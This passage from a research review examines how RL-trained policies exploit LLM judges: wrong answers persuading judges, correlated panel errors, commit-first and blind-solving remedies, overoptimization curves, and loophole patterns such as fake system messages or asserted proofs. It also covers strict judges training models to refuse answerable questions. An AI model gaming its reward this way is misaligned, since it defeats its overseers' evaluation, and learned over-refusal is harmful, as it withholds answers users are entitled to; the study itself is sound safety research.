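The first term on the right is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, because f and t are then both 1 and the gap equals 1 − a. After training, the four models reached 76% to 93% of this limit.

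Persuasion would therefore earn little extra reward for a policy that is mostly right, and the judge would have few wrong answers to mark as preferred for DPO. The risk is greatest for policies working near the limit of their ability, where they get many answers wrong.

This is also the main limit on Zhou's result, because the answer format kept accuracy artificially low. With reasoning switched on, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. No developer would train Qwen3-4B on GSM8K without reasoning, so the experiment is best treated as a model of harder tasks, on which a policy often fails even when it reasons. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* gives some support for this interpretation. It let small policies write ordinary worked solutions for fixed judges, and still found that the judges accepted a growing share of answers with no detectable gain in accuracy.

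Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, changing only the random seed, and drift appeared in three of the runs. In those three, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. Their answers also became much longer, and the share cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to 40–44%. In the other two runs, acceptance fell slightly. A single run without drift is therefore poor evidence that a training setup is safe.

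### Errors that fool other judges

The 4-billion-parameter policy learned to convince judges that had played no part in its training, not just to exploit a quirk of one judge. In Zhou's tests, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the policy's wrong answers from before training and 57% of those from after it. Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%. Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the policy's own family, accepted 77% of the wrong answers written after training.

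Zhou also formed a panel of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only if all three did. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the panel accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers (the average over three runs was 65%). Llama, the strictest judge, accepted 57% by itself in that run, so the other two rejected almost none of the wrong answers that Llama accepted. Correlated errors explain only part of the panel's high acceptance rate, because three judges with the same individual acceptance rates but independent errors would still have accepted 47%.

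Zhou argues that voting does not help, assuming that some wrong answers look more plausible than others and that every judge is more likely to accept those. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 80% of those and 20% of the others. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the wrong answers. Instead, all three would accept 0.8³ = 51% of the plausible half and 0.2³ = 1% of the other half, or 26% of all wrong answers.

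If training makes all the wrong answers plausible, the panel accepts 51% of them. If training also pushes each judge's acceptance rate towards 100%, the panel's rate approaches 100% too. The same is true of majority voting and of any other rule under which an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection. The argument fails if one of the judges responds to something other than plausibility, such as its own solution to the problem.

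When Zhou used the panel's verdicts as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. For Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, the share rose from 56% to 85%. Using a judge from another family didn't solve the problem either. A Qwen policy trained on a Llama judge's verdicts ended with a gap of about 40 points.

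Other work measures how much a panel's members duplicate each other. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much statistical evidence as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the correlation was 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, worth about 2.2. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

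Neither of these experiments involved arithmetic. Hossain and colleagues' ten judges compared pairs of responses, and Kohli's main test was about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the truth. Some of the "errors" in that test may be reasonable minority readings, a problem that doesn't arise in arithmetic.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among more accurate models, and also among models that share a developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues tested three judges from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on 91–93% of the pairs in one benchmark, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker open models to a larger frontier panel made the errors more independent, but the mixed panel was slightly less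 accurate than those three frontier judges alone.

On code, shared errors matter more than they did in Zhou's arithmetic runs. Three judges assessed wrong programs from an untrained Qwen3-1.7B and accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of them. All three accepted the same 16%, which is 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent, but still lower than the strictest judge's rate alone. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) likewise found that unanimous panels let through fewer wrong database queries than single judges, though larger panels also rejected more correct ones.

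Panels can therefore be useful for filtering answers that have not been optimised to gain their approval. They are much less useful as a reward, because a policy can learn what makes errors plausible and produce wrong answers that the whole panel accepts.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then tried commit-first judging, which required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The judge could still see the policy's answer throughout, but the share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%. The test had only 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer.

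In a stricter version, called blind solving, the judge solves the problem before seeing the policy's answer. On the full test set, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before training and 1.0% after, along with 97% of right ones, so the model could already check these answers before training.

Zhou concludes that a visible answer anchors the judge, which then assesses whether that answer looks right instead of finding its own. Lin, Wei and colleagues had reached a related conclusion in *Do Before You Judge*. Across 11 models and 21 tasks, they found that how well a model solves problems correlates only weakly with how well it judges solutions, mainly because judges are sensitive to the responses they are shown. Their remedy also uses the judge's own answer as a reference.

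Extra reasoning may explain part of the improvement. In the Gemma experiment, an ordinary Qwen3-4B judge accepted 62–64% of the wrong answers from two drifting runs, while the same model accepted at most 1% after solving the problems blind. But the blind solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, and the ordinary Gemma judge in those runs had only 256. The test that kept the answer visible is better evidence for anchoring, because Zhou describes its two judges as differing only in whether they had to commit to an answer first.

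A judge with a reference answer can still misjudge if it is free to give an overall opinion instead of having to check for a match. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of wrong answers when it lacked the correct ones and still accepted 17% when it had them. In commit-first judging, the judge writes its own number and must then accept only answers that match it. This works well in arithmetic, where right answers match exactly. In Zou and colleagues' tests on images, comparing candidates with the judge's own short answer helped less, because a candidate could include a true detail that the short answer left out.

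### What limits a commit-first judge

A commit-first judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake itself. The accepted errors therefore can't outnumber the judge's own errors, so

gap ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy.

As a judge, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, which limits the gap to 7 points. The policy was wrong on about 80% of the questions, so the false-positive rate could be at most about 9%, even if all the judge's errors fell on those questions. The measured rate was lower because two models that are both wrong often give different numbers.

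The false-positive rate can be higher when the policy is accurate. If the policy is wrong on 10% of the questions and the judge makes the same mistakes on 7% of all questions, the judge accepts 70% of the wrong answers. The gap would still be at most 7 points, but the remaining errors would be the ones the judge fails to catch. Zhou's results depend on the two models making largely independent mistakes.

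Zhou also uses the limit to test whether a judge is working independently. The judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers to the audited questions, which is more than an independent solver with a 7% error rate on those questions could accept. The excess, Δ, is 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649. If the judge did compute its own answer, the policy's answer must have influenced it by at least 2Δ² = 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits. The judge may instead have approved the wrong answers without computing anything.

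Zhou then used blind solving as the reward for a Qwen3-4B policy. Over three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audit. Under the ordinary reward, the false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 65% to 89%. With Gemma as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the blind solver, the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5% in all three runs. The new reward stopped the policy from earning reward by persuading the judge, but accuracy stayed roughly flat in both experiments.

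The policy must also have no control over the judge's reference answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that wrote 32 answers to each problem and was rewarded for those that matched the most common one. At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained on the correct answers. On a set of about 17,000 competition problems, its test accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to give almost the same final answer to every question.

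*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from science questions with the same kind of reward. A model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Its other attempts also ended in 0, so it received the full reward. If a policy's own answers set the standard, it can make them agree more easily than it can make them correct. Using a separate, frozen solver to set the standard stops the policy from earning reward by agreeing with itself, though it could still learn to copy the solver's mistakes.

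### Choosing the best of 16 programs

A developer can exploit a judge's errors without training anything. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the judge chooses one. A larger N makes it more likely that the answers include a wrong one that the judge mistakes for a correct one. Zhou tested this on 120 recent programming problems, with Qwen3-1.7B writing 16 programs for each. Hidden unit tests, which run a program on known cases, served as the ground truth.

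With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points. When the judge chose from 16 programs, the gap grew to 59 points. The chosen programs passed the tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for a single attempt, so the extra choice mostly raised the acceptance rate, not the pass rate. Zhou found the same kind of gap in competition mathematics. It reached 35 points with 16 candidates, though there were only 30 problems and nearly a third of the answers had no readable result.

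The table shows the gap in percentage points when different Qwen3 judges chose from the same programs.

| Judge | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reported | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Not reported | 22.5 |

Committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge worse, since most of its solutions were wrong. It helped the 8-billion-parameter judge but left a gap of almost 23 points. Two correct programs can look different, so the judge can't check for an exact match as it does with numbers. Instead, the judge first committed to a sketch of an algorithm, then decided whether the candidate agreed with it. Making it write a complete runnable program instead of a sketch gave almost the same gap. The bound from arithmetic doesn't apply here, because a judge with a correct solution can still misread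 the candidate program.

The wording of the instructions also strongly affected ordinary judges. On the same 1,920 programs, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of −11 points with strict instructions, because it accepted so few programs, and a gap of +72 points with more lenient ones.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tried the remedy with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to small Python tasks, eight at a time for twelve rounds, and the two highest-scoring ones seeded the next round. Half the score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Hidden tests measured correctness separately.

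One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The winning program merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which do not touch. The judge noticed the responsible line, described what it did and praised it. In the commit-first runs, the judge solved the task once before scoring anything, as in blind solving. None of the 96 programs in either of those runs scored highly but failed the hidden tests.

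Having the judge commit to its own solution first did harm on a second task, parsing written durations. The number of faulty programs that it scored highly rose from 37 and 41 in the two ordinary runs to 50 and 75 in the two runs where it committed first. The judge's own solution accepted malformed input and passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests. In one run, the programs settled at exactly that pass rate while the judge rated them almost perfect. In the other, they recovered to 96%.

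Gozel recommends checking beforehand whether the judge can solve the task, a check that cost pennies. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three and was much harder to fool when used as an ordinary judge. Neither solved the duration task. The check correctly flagged the duration task, but Opus's result on intervals makes the success there look partly lucky, because Opus could easily have committed to one of its wrong solutions. Only two of the four tasks showed any mismatch, so the evidence covers very few kinds of error.

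Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, also examined the default judge settings in eight popular software frameworks. None of the 24 relevant configurations made the judge commit to an answer first. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the candidate answer already visible, which is similar to the instruction Zhou's judge had when it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

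## How soon training finds a judge's errors, and which it finds first

Zhou compared policies before and after training, which shows how unreliable a judge's verdicts can become but not how quickly. A developer might hope to train against an imperfect judge and stop before the policy learns to exploit it. That works only if accuracy rises first and the developer can tell when it stops rising.

### Rewards that help before they hurt

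The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences, and a policy then trained on the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising. The larger model's score, which counted as the truth, rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

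true score = d × (α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. The true score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so training could go further before the true score began to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. On such answers, the reward model may, for example, keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

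*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods. More preference data also delays the harm, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further brings no more benefit and risks harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

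The rise and fall also occurs when the judge is a language model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a judge that had no answer key. In the baseline without a debate opponent, the policy's accuracy climbed from a little below the judge's own 67% to about 73%. It then declined while the reward kept rising, so the turning point was visible only when accuracy was measured against the answers hidden from the judge.

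### Twelve pairings of judge and policy

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang found no helpful phase in most runs. Wang used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the GSM8K word problems. Eight frozen judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families supplied the rewards. Wang paired the smaller policy with seven of them and the larger with five, and ran each of the 12 pairings two to four times. The judge saw the problem and the worked solution but no answer key, and had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. The reward was the judge's calibrated confidence in "yes".

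Before training, Wang set a threshold for each pairing to measure acceptance, chosen so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of 200 test problems before training. Skill is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Depth is how far the false-positive rate moved from its starting value towards 100%, averaged over steps 101 to 150. The other columns are also percentages.

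| Judge | Skill before training | Accepted before | Accepted after 150 steps | Correct after 150 steps | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68 | 100 | 9 | 98 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 62 | 100 | 2 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 60 | 91 | 11 | 83 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 59 | 94 | 21 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 60 | 88 | 30 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57 | 91 | 25 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47 | 58 | 33 | 37 |

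With Qwen2.5-3B as judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, so the gap between them grew from 24 to 66 points. The larger policy's accuracy began at 61% and ended between 43% and 61%, depending on the judge. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points at any checkpoint in any of the 12 pairings. Individual runs gained up to 8.5 points, and 200 problems are too few to rule out small improvements.

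The results would have looked better in the training log. Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 pairings, in one case from 24% to 39%. Sampled answers often differ from the policy's most probable answer, and training made them differ less. After 50 steps with the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 23 percentage points on random samples but by only 3.5 points on its most probable answers, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Wang checked three other pairings with rising accuracy and found the same pattern.

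As a control, Wang repeated the training, this time rewarding correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy on 500 problems rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their verdicts. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. However, the large falls in its accuracy under the judges can be attributed to them, because its accuracy stayed at about 32% in the control.

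The errors the judges accepted were ordinary. After 57 training steps, the larger policy wrote the solution that added 5, 8 and 28 pictures to get 31, and Qwen2.5-7B, the most skilled judge, scored it 0.82 out of 1. Among 220 accepted answers marked as wrong, the first mistake was a faulty plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the accepted wrong solutions were shorter than the rejected ones, so the policies did not gain approval by writing more. The policies had also written such solutions before training, and the judges had accepted some of them.

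### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

Wang designed the pairings to compare two explanations of how soon and how deeply a policy exploits its judge. The first is the gap in ability between the policy and the judge. Kenton and colleagues, for example, write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. If this explanation is correct, a judge that works today may fail once the policy improves, and developers must keep upgrading it. The second is the judge's own skill at telling right answers from wrong ones, in which case developers can learn most of what they need by testing the judge before training.

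Wang defined the gap as

logit(judge's skill) − logit(policy's accuracy),

where logit(x) = log(x ÷ (1 − x)). By this measure, Qwen2.5-3B had a bigger lead over the smaller policy (2.40) than Qwen2.5-7B had over the larger one (1.49). If a lead protects the judge, the first pairing should have held out longer. Instead, it reached a depth of 50% after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the second, and levelled off at 82% compared with 41%. Another comparison chosen in advance gave a similar result. Gao and colleagues had also found that policy size mattered little. Their policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters opened up almost the same gap between the reward and the true score.

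Across all 12 pairings, depth had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's skill (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap, with an interval that included zero. This suggests that depth is more closely related to skill than to the gap, but the two correlations could be equally strong. Skill is part of the formula for the gap, and with only two policies the two measures mostly move together. Neither measure's correlation with speed was clearly different from zero.

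A judge's measured skill also depends partly on the policy. Wang tested each judge on answers from the policy it would train, and all four judges that were paired with both policies were worse at sorting the larger policy's answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.74 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.68 on the larger one's. A better policy's mistakes may be harder to spot. If so, a judge would need to be tested again when the policy changes, even if the judge's own skill is what matters.

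The pairings provide the least evidence about the case that most worries proponents of the gap explanation, a judge weaker than the policy. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it solved nearly as many problems (58.5% compared with 61%). It showed no sign of a gap effect, but the judge Wang compared it with already had a depth of 97%, so there was little room for a worse result. Kenton and colleagues used a weaker judge, and when they weakened it further by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it faster. Both explanations predict this, because the change both lowered the judge's skill and widened the gap.

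A judge's size alone is a poor guide to its skill. Within each family, the larger judge did better, but among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the depth was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo. Testing a judge on the policy's own answers is more informative. In a blind test on three new judges, ranking them by skill measured beforehand correctly predicted their order of depth, though a random guess would be right one time in six.

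### Exposure: what the policy writes and what the judge accepts

A more accurate judge can still provide a worse reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers, which are judges that compare the policy's final answer with the correct one. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and measured its accuracy on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. It accepted 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. But after about 450 iterations of training a policy on its verdicts, the reward rose sharply and true accuracy collapsed, because the policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text. Training on the original verifier's verdicts caused no collapse, although the researchers could fool it with similar replies.

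In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) explain this by asking what the policy is likely to try. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge then accepts it. They define a pattern's exposure as

share of the policy's replies that follow the pattern × share of those the judge accepts.

Multiplying this by the 256 replies in each training step gives the expected number of rewarded replies per step at the start of training.

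Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns that contain no real answer, such as stray symbols, an opening phrase with nothing after it, or a bare claim to be correct. Their judges were given the correct answer, which was enough to reject such replies. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of these patterns on its own in only 19 of about 175,000 replies. The researchers therefore added the patterns to a short round of fine-tuning, varying the amount to create different starting policies, and measured exposure before reinforcement learning began.

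Two runs against the same judge, with two added patterns each, show why both factors matter.

| Run | Pattern | Share of replies (%) | Accepted (%) | Rewarded replies per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claims authority for the answer | 2.13 | 61 | 3.3 |
| A | Asserts a proof without giving one | 0.59 | 90 | 1.4 |
| B | Asserts a proof without giving one | 1.40 | 90 | 3.2 |
| B | Poses as a system message | 1.87 | 30 | 1.4 |

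The exposure in the first row is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3. In run A, the policy exploited claims of authority first because it wrote them more often, even though asserted proofs fooled the judge more easily. In run B, it exploited asserted proofs first because the judge accepted them three times as readily as fake system messages, which the policy wrote more often. In both runs, and in four more of the same design, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure.

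The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest frequency in 2. The false-positive rate was a much better predictor of whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the runs with the four core judges, it scored 0.94 on the same kind of measure used for the judges' skill above, while exposure scored 0.97.

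Exposure also predicted when a pattern took off. The first exploited patterns did so after the policy had collected a few hundred rewarded replies, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. In the main runs, no pattern that started below 1.9 rewarded replies per step took off within the 300 steps.

Lyu and colleagues also tested the two verifiers from Huang and colleagues' puzzle. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but it accepted two of the empty patterns 63% and 61% of the time, while the original accepted them 13% and 37% of the time. With the same starting policies and hard problems, training exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one. Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how a verifier will judge replies that nobody would ordinarily write.

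When the researchers added a rule rejecting the pattern that had won an earlier run, another pattern took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. Exposure predicted the new winner in one of these two runs. Exposure describes the policy before training, so it can't predict later changes of strategy. In several runs, the first winner gave way to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. Once most replies follow the first pattern, a reply earns a positive advantage only if the judge scores it higher than replies that follow that pattern.

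A policy's habits can also shift before it exploits anything. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus for a chosen feature. Across two datasets and four kinds of bias, the policy began exploiting the bonus between step 68 and step 478 in six of the eight settings, and never did in the other two. On an instruction-following dataset, it began exploiting a bonus for particular words at step 116, but one for praising its own answer only at step 478. Early in training, the favoured words had appeared slightly more often in good answers, while self-praise had appeared more often in bad ones. Rewarding good answers would therefore have made the words more frequent and self-praise rarer, exposing the policy to the first bonus more often and the second less often.

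### Why hard problems make it worse

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, policies exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, some patterns began with up to 9.4 rewarded replies per step and still did not spread. The same three starting policies were trained with each of the four core judges on both sets, giving 12 matched pairs of runs. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a pattern only on the hard problems, and the reverse never occurred.

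The cause probably lies in how GRPO compares answers within a group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted reply has the advantage

√(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q).

If an empty reply is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, q is 1/8 and the reply's advantage is about 2.5. The advantage falls to about 0.5 if the judge also accepts five honest answers, which raises q to 6/8. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted 19–23% of replies on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones, so an accepted empty reply pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

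Rejected replies matter too, because they have negative advantages. Suppose a judge accepts an empty pattern 61% of the time. If it accepts 21% of all replies, the pattern does much better than average and training makes it more common. If it accepts 64% of all replies, the pattern does slightly worse than average and training makes it rarer. Honest answers therefore keep the pattern from spreading only where the policy can produce enough of them. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

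The order of the problems may matter for the same reason. *SimHack* (2026) found that, in training on programming tasks, moving from easy problems to hard ones led to reward hacking earlier than many other orders did. This may be because the hard problems then come together late in training, when few correct programs compete with a shortcut. Sampling more programs per problem could also make reward hacking start sooner, since a rare shortcut is more likely to turn up.

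It is uncertain how far exposure carries over to ordinary training. Without the added examples, the starting exposure would have been about 70 times too low for any of the patterns to spread, even with a judge that accepted every empty reply. Lyu and colleagues also used one small policy and looked only for patterns they already knew, and a larger policy might find others.

Training finds fluent wrong answers without such help. In Wang's runs with the smaller policy and Qwen2.5-3B as judge, about three-quarters of the 64 answers in each early step were wrong, and the judge initially accepted about 27% of those, or roughly 13 per step. With Qwen2.5-7B as judge, it was about 8 per step, and the policy took nearly three times as long to reach a depth of 30%. The comparison is rough because these errors are too varied to count as one pattern, but it suggests one reason why accuracy hardly rose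 before it fell, since the policy didn't have to discover a loophole first. Another reason is that these policies had little to gain from such short training, as the control with correct answers showed, whereas Kenton and colleagues' policy had ability that training could still bring out.

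## What a judge's verdicts on facts teach about new questions

The empty replies in Lyu and colleagues' experiments could earn reward on almost any question, so a policy that learned one could use it everywhere. But if a judge accepts the wrong author for one novel, that mistake doesn't apply to any other novel. Yue and Vance used 814 training runs to test what a policy carries over from verdicts on facts to questions it never trained on.

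### Making the judge strict enough

Each run trained Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B to answer short questions from memory or reply "I don't know". Training used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from PopQA, TriviaQA or NQ-open, and the model was then tested on about 750 others. An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. "True reward" is this score recomputed using the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts and multiplied by 100, so a model that always abstains gets 50.

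The training rewards came from several graders. One was the answer key, and five were judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters that did not see the correct answer. Two others, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a small judge that was shown the correct answer, had better knowledge. The rest were scripted graders, whose mistakes Yue and Vance chose.

A lenient judge can't teach a model to abstain. At its default setting, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted so many answers that guessing nearly always earned more reward than "I don't know". After training with this judge, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. Telling the judge to accept only answers it was certain of hardly changed its acceptance rate. Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85 helped somewhat, but Qwen still gave twice as many wrong answers as it did with the key. Yue and Vance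 therefore raised the probability of correctness required for the judge to accept an answer.

This has a cost even for a very knowledgeable judge. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share A of all answers, it must reject at least

1 − A ÷ ρ

of the right ones. On PopQA, 83% of Llama's answers were right. At the strictest setting, the Qwen judge accepted 37% of all answers, so it had to reject at least 1 − 0.37 ÷ 0.83, or about 55%, of the right ones. It accepted only answers that it rated above 98% likely to be correct. Most of its rejections were therefore of answers it considered probably right, and small differences in its confidence decided which ones.

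### Single answers stay with their questions

One scripted grader used a hash, a calculation that turns text into an effectively random number, to choose which 35% of all possible wrong answers to accept. These choices had no pattern that a model could learn. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is chance. The model had memorised which wrong answers earned reward on each training question.

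Real judges had nearly the same effect. On training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points.

Training with correct verdicts carried over to new questions little better. A model trained by a grader that knows the truth might learn which of its own answers to trust. To test this, Yue and Vance compared the trained models with a simple rule applied to the untrained model. It answered each new question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least, on as many questions as the trained model did. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Models trained with Sonnet as the judge scored 0.3 points above it, and models trained with the judge that had the correct answers scored 1.0 points above it, but both of these differences could be due to chance.

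Training with these three graders changed 1.5 to 2.0 answers per hundred from wrong to right, and 1.1 to 1.5 from right to wrong. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because answers also changed in both directions when the reward used no correct answers. With those changes subtracted, the graders' knowledge added 0.4 to 1.2 right answers per hundred new questions.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) supports this result. It compares models at equal answer rates and concludes that training a model to abstain, rather than selecting its answers by confidence, changes how it answers but not how it abstains. Training does save computation, since the model can do in one attempt what previously took 32.

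The result probably depends on the subject, since a method that solves one equation may solve another, but learning who wrote one novel doesn't help with the next. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved greatly on new mathematics problems when it was rewarded using an answer key. Yue and Vance also used a penalty that kept their models close to the untrained versions, which limited how much any answer could change.

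### Twelve rejected capitals

Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of 270 former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, and of all 65 on a separate list of present-day states. None of these questions appeared in training. After training with the strict Qwen judge, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 former-state capitals and 1% of the 65 present-day ones.

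The training set had 17 questions about capitals of former states, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly. The judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. One was "Rome" for the Roman Republic, which the judge gave a 96% chance of being correct, but the threshold was 98%.

A strict grader also makes models refuse some questions about the capitals of former states, even when it is no stricter about former states than about other topics. Yue and Vance made the answer key reject right answers at random, often enough that models trained with it abstained as often as models trained with the judges. Llama then refused 50% of the questions about former-state capitals, and Qwen refused 19%. With the four judges they tested most closely, Llama refused 89–98% and Qwen 53–82%.

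To isolate the cause, they wrote a grader that copied a strict Mistral judge's rejections, then set its verdicts on the 12 capitals by hand. Everything else stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of known former-state capitals that the trained models refused. None of these capitals were in the training set.

| Training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 15 |
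| 4 | 85 | 41 |
| 8 | 91 | 81 |
| 12 | 97 | 76 |

The effect was even clearer with a grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the questions about the capitals of former states when this grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. Each condition had three runs, and the two sets of results did not overlap. Each question came up about five times, and Llama wrote eight answers each time, so rejecting all 12 answers meant up to about 490 rejections, which was still only 1.6% of the verdicts in a run.

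The trained models also distinguished former states from present-day ones more sharply than their judges did. Of the capitals that Llama knew, a strict OLMo judge would have rejected 84% for former states and 46% for present-day ones. The Llama models it trained refused 89% and 5%. A model cannot consult the judge about a new question, so it has to rely on something it can recognise in the question. Models trained by a strict judge also refused many capitals of little-known places that exist today, so the boundary they learned wasn't exactly "former states".

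The same problem appeared with questions of the form "In what country is X?" On a fresh set, Llama models trained by strict judges refused 83% of the answers that Llama had been sure of and right about. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

Training had changed the models' willingness to answer much more than their knowledge. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" and similar refusals, the Llama model trained by the strict Qwen judge gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about.

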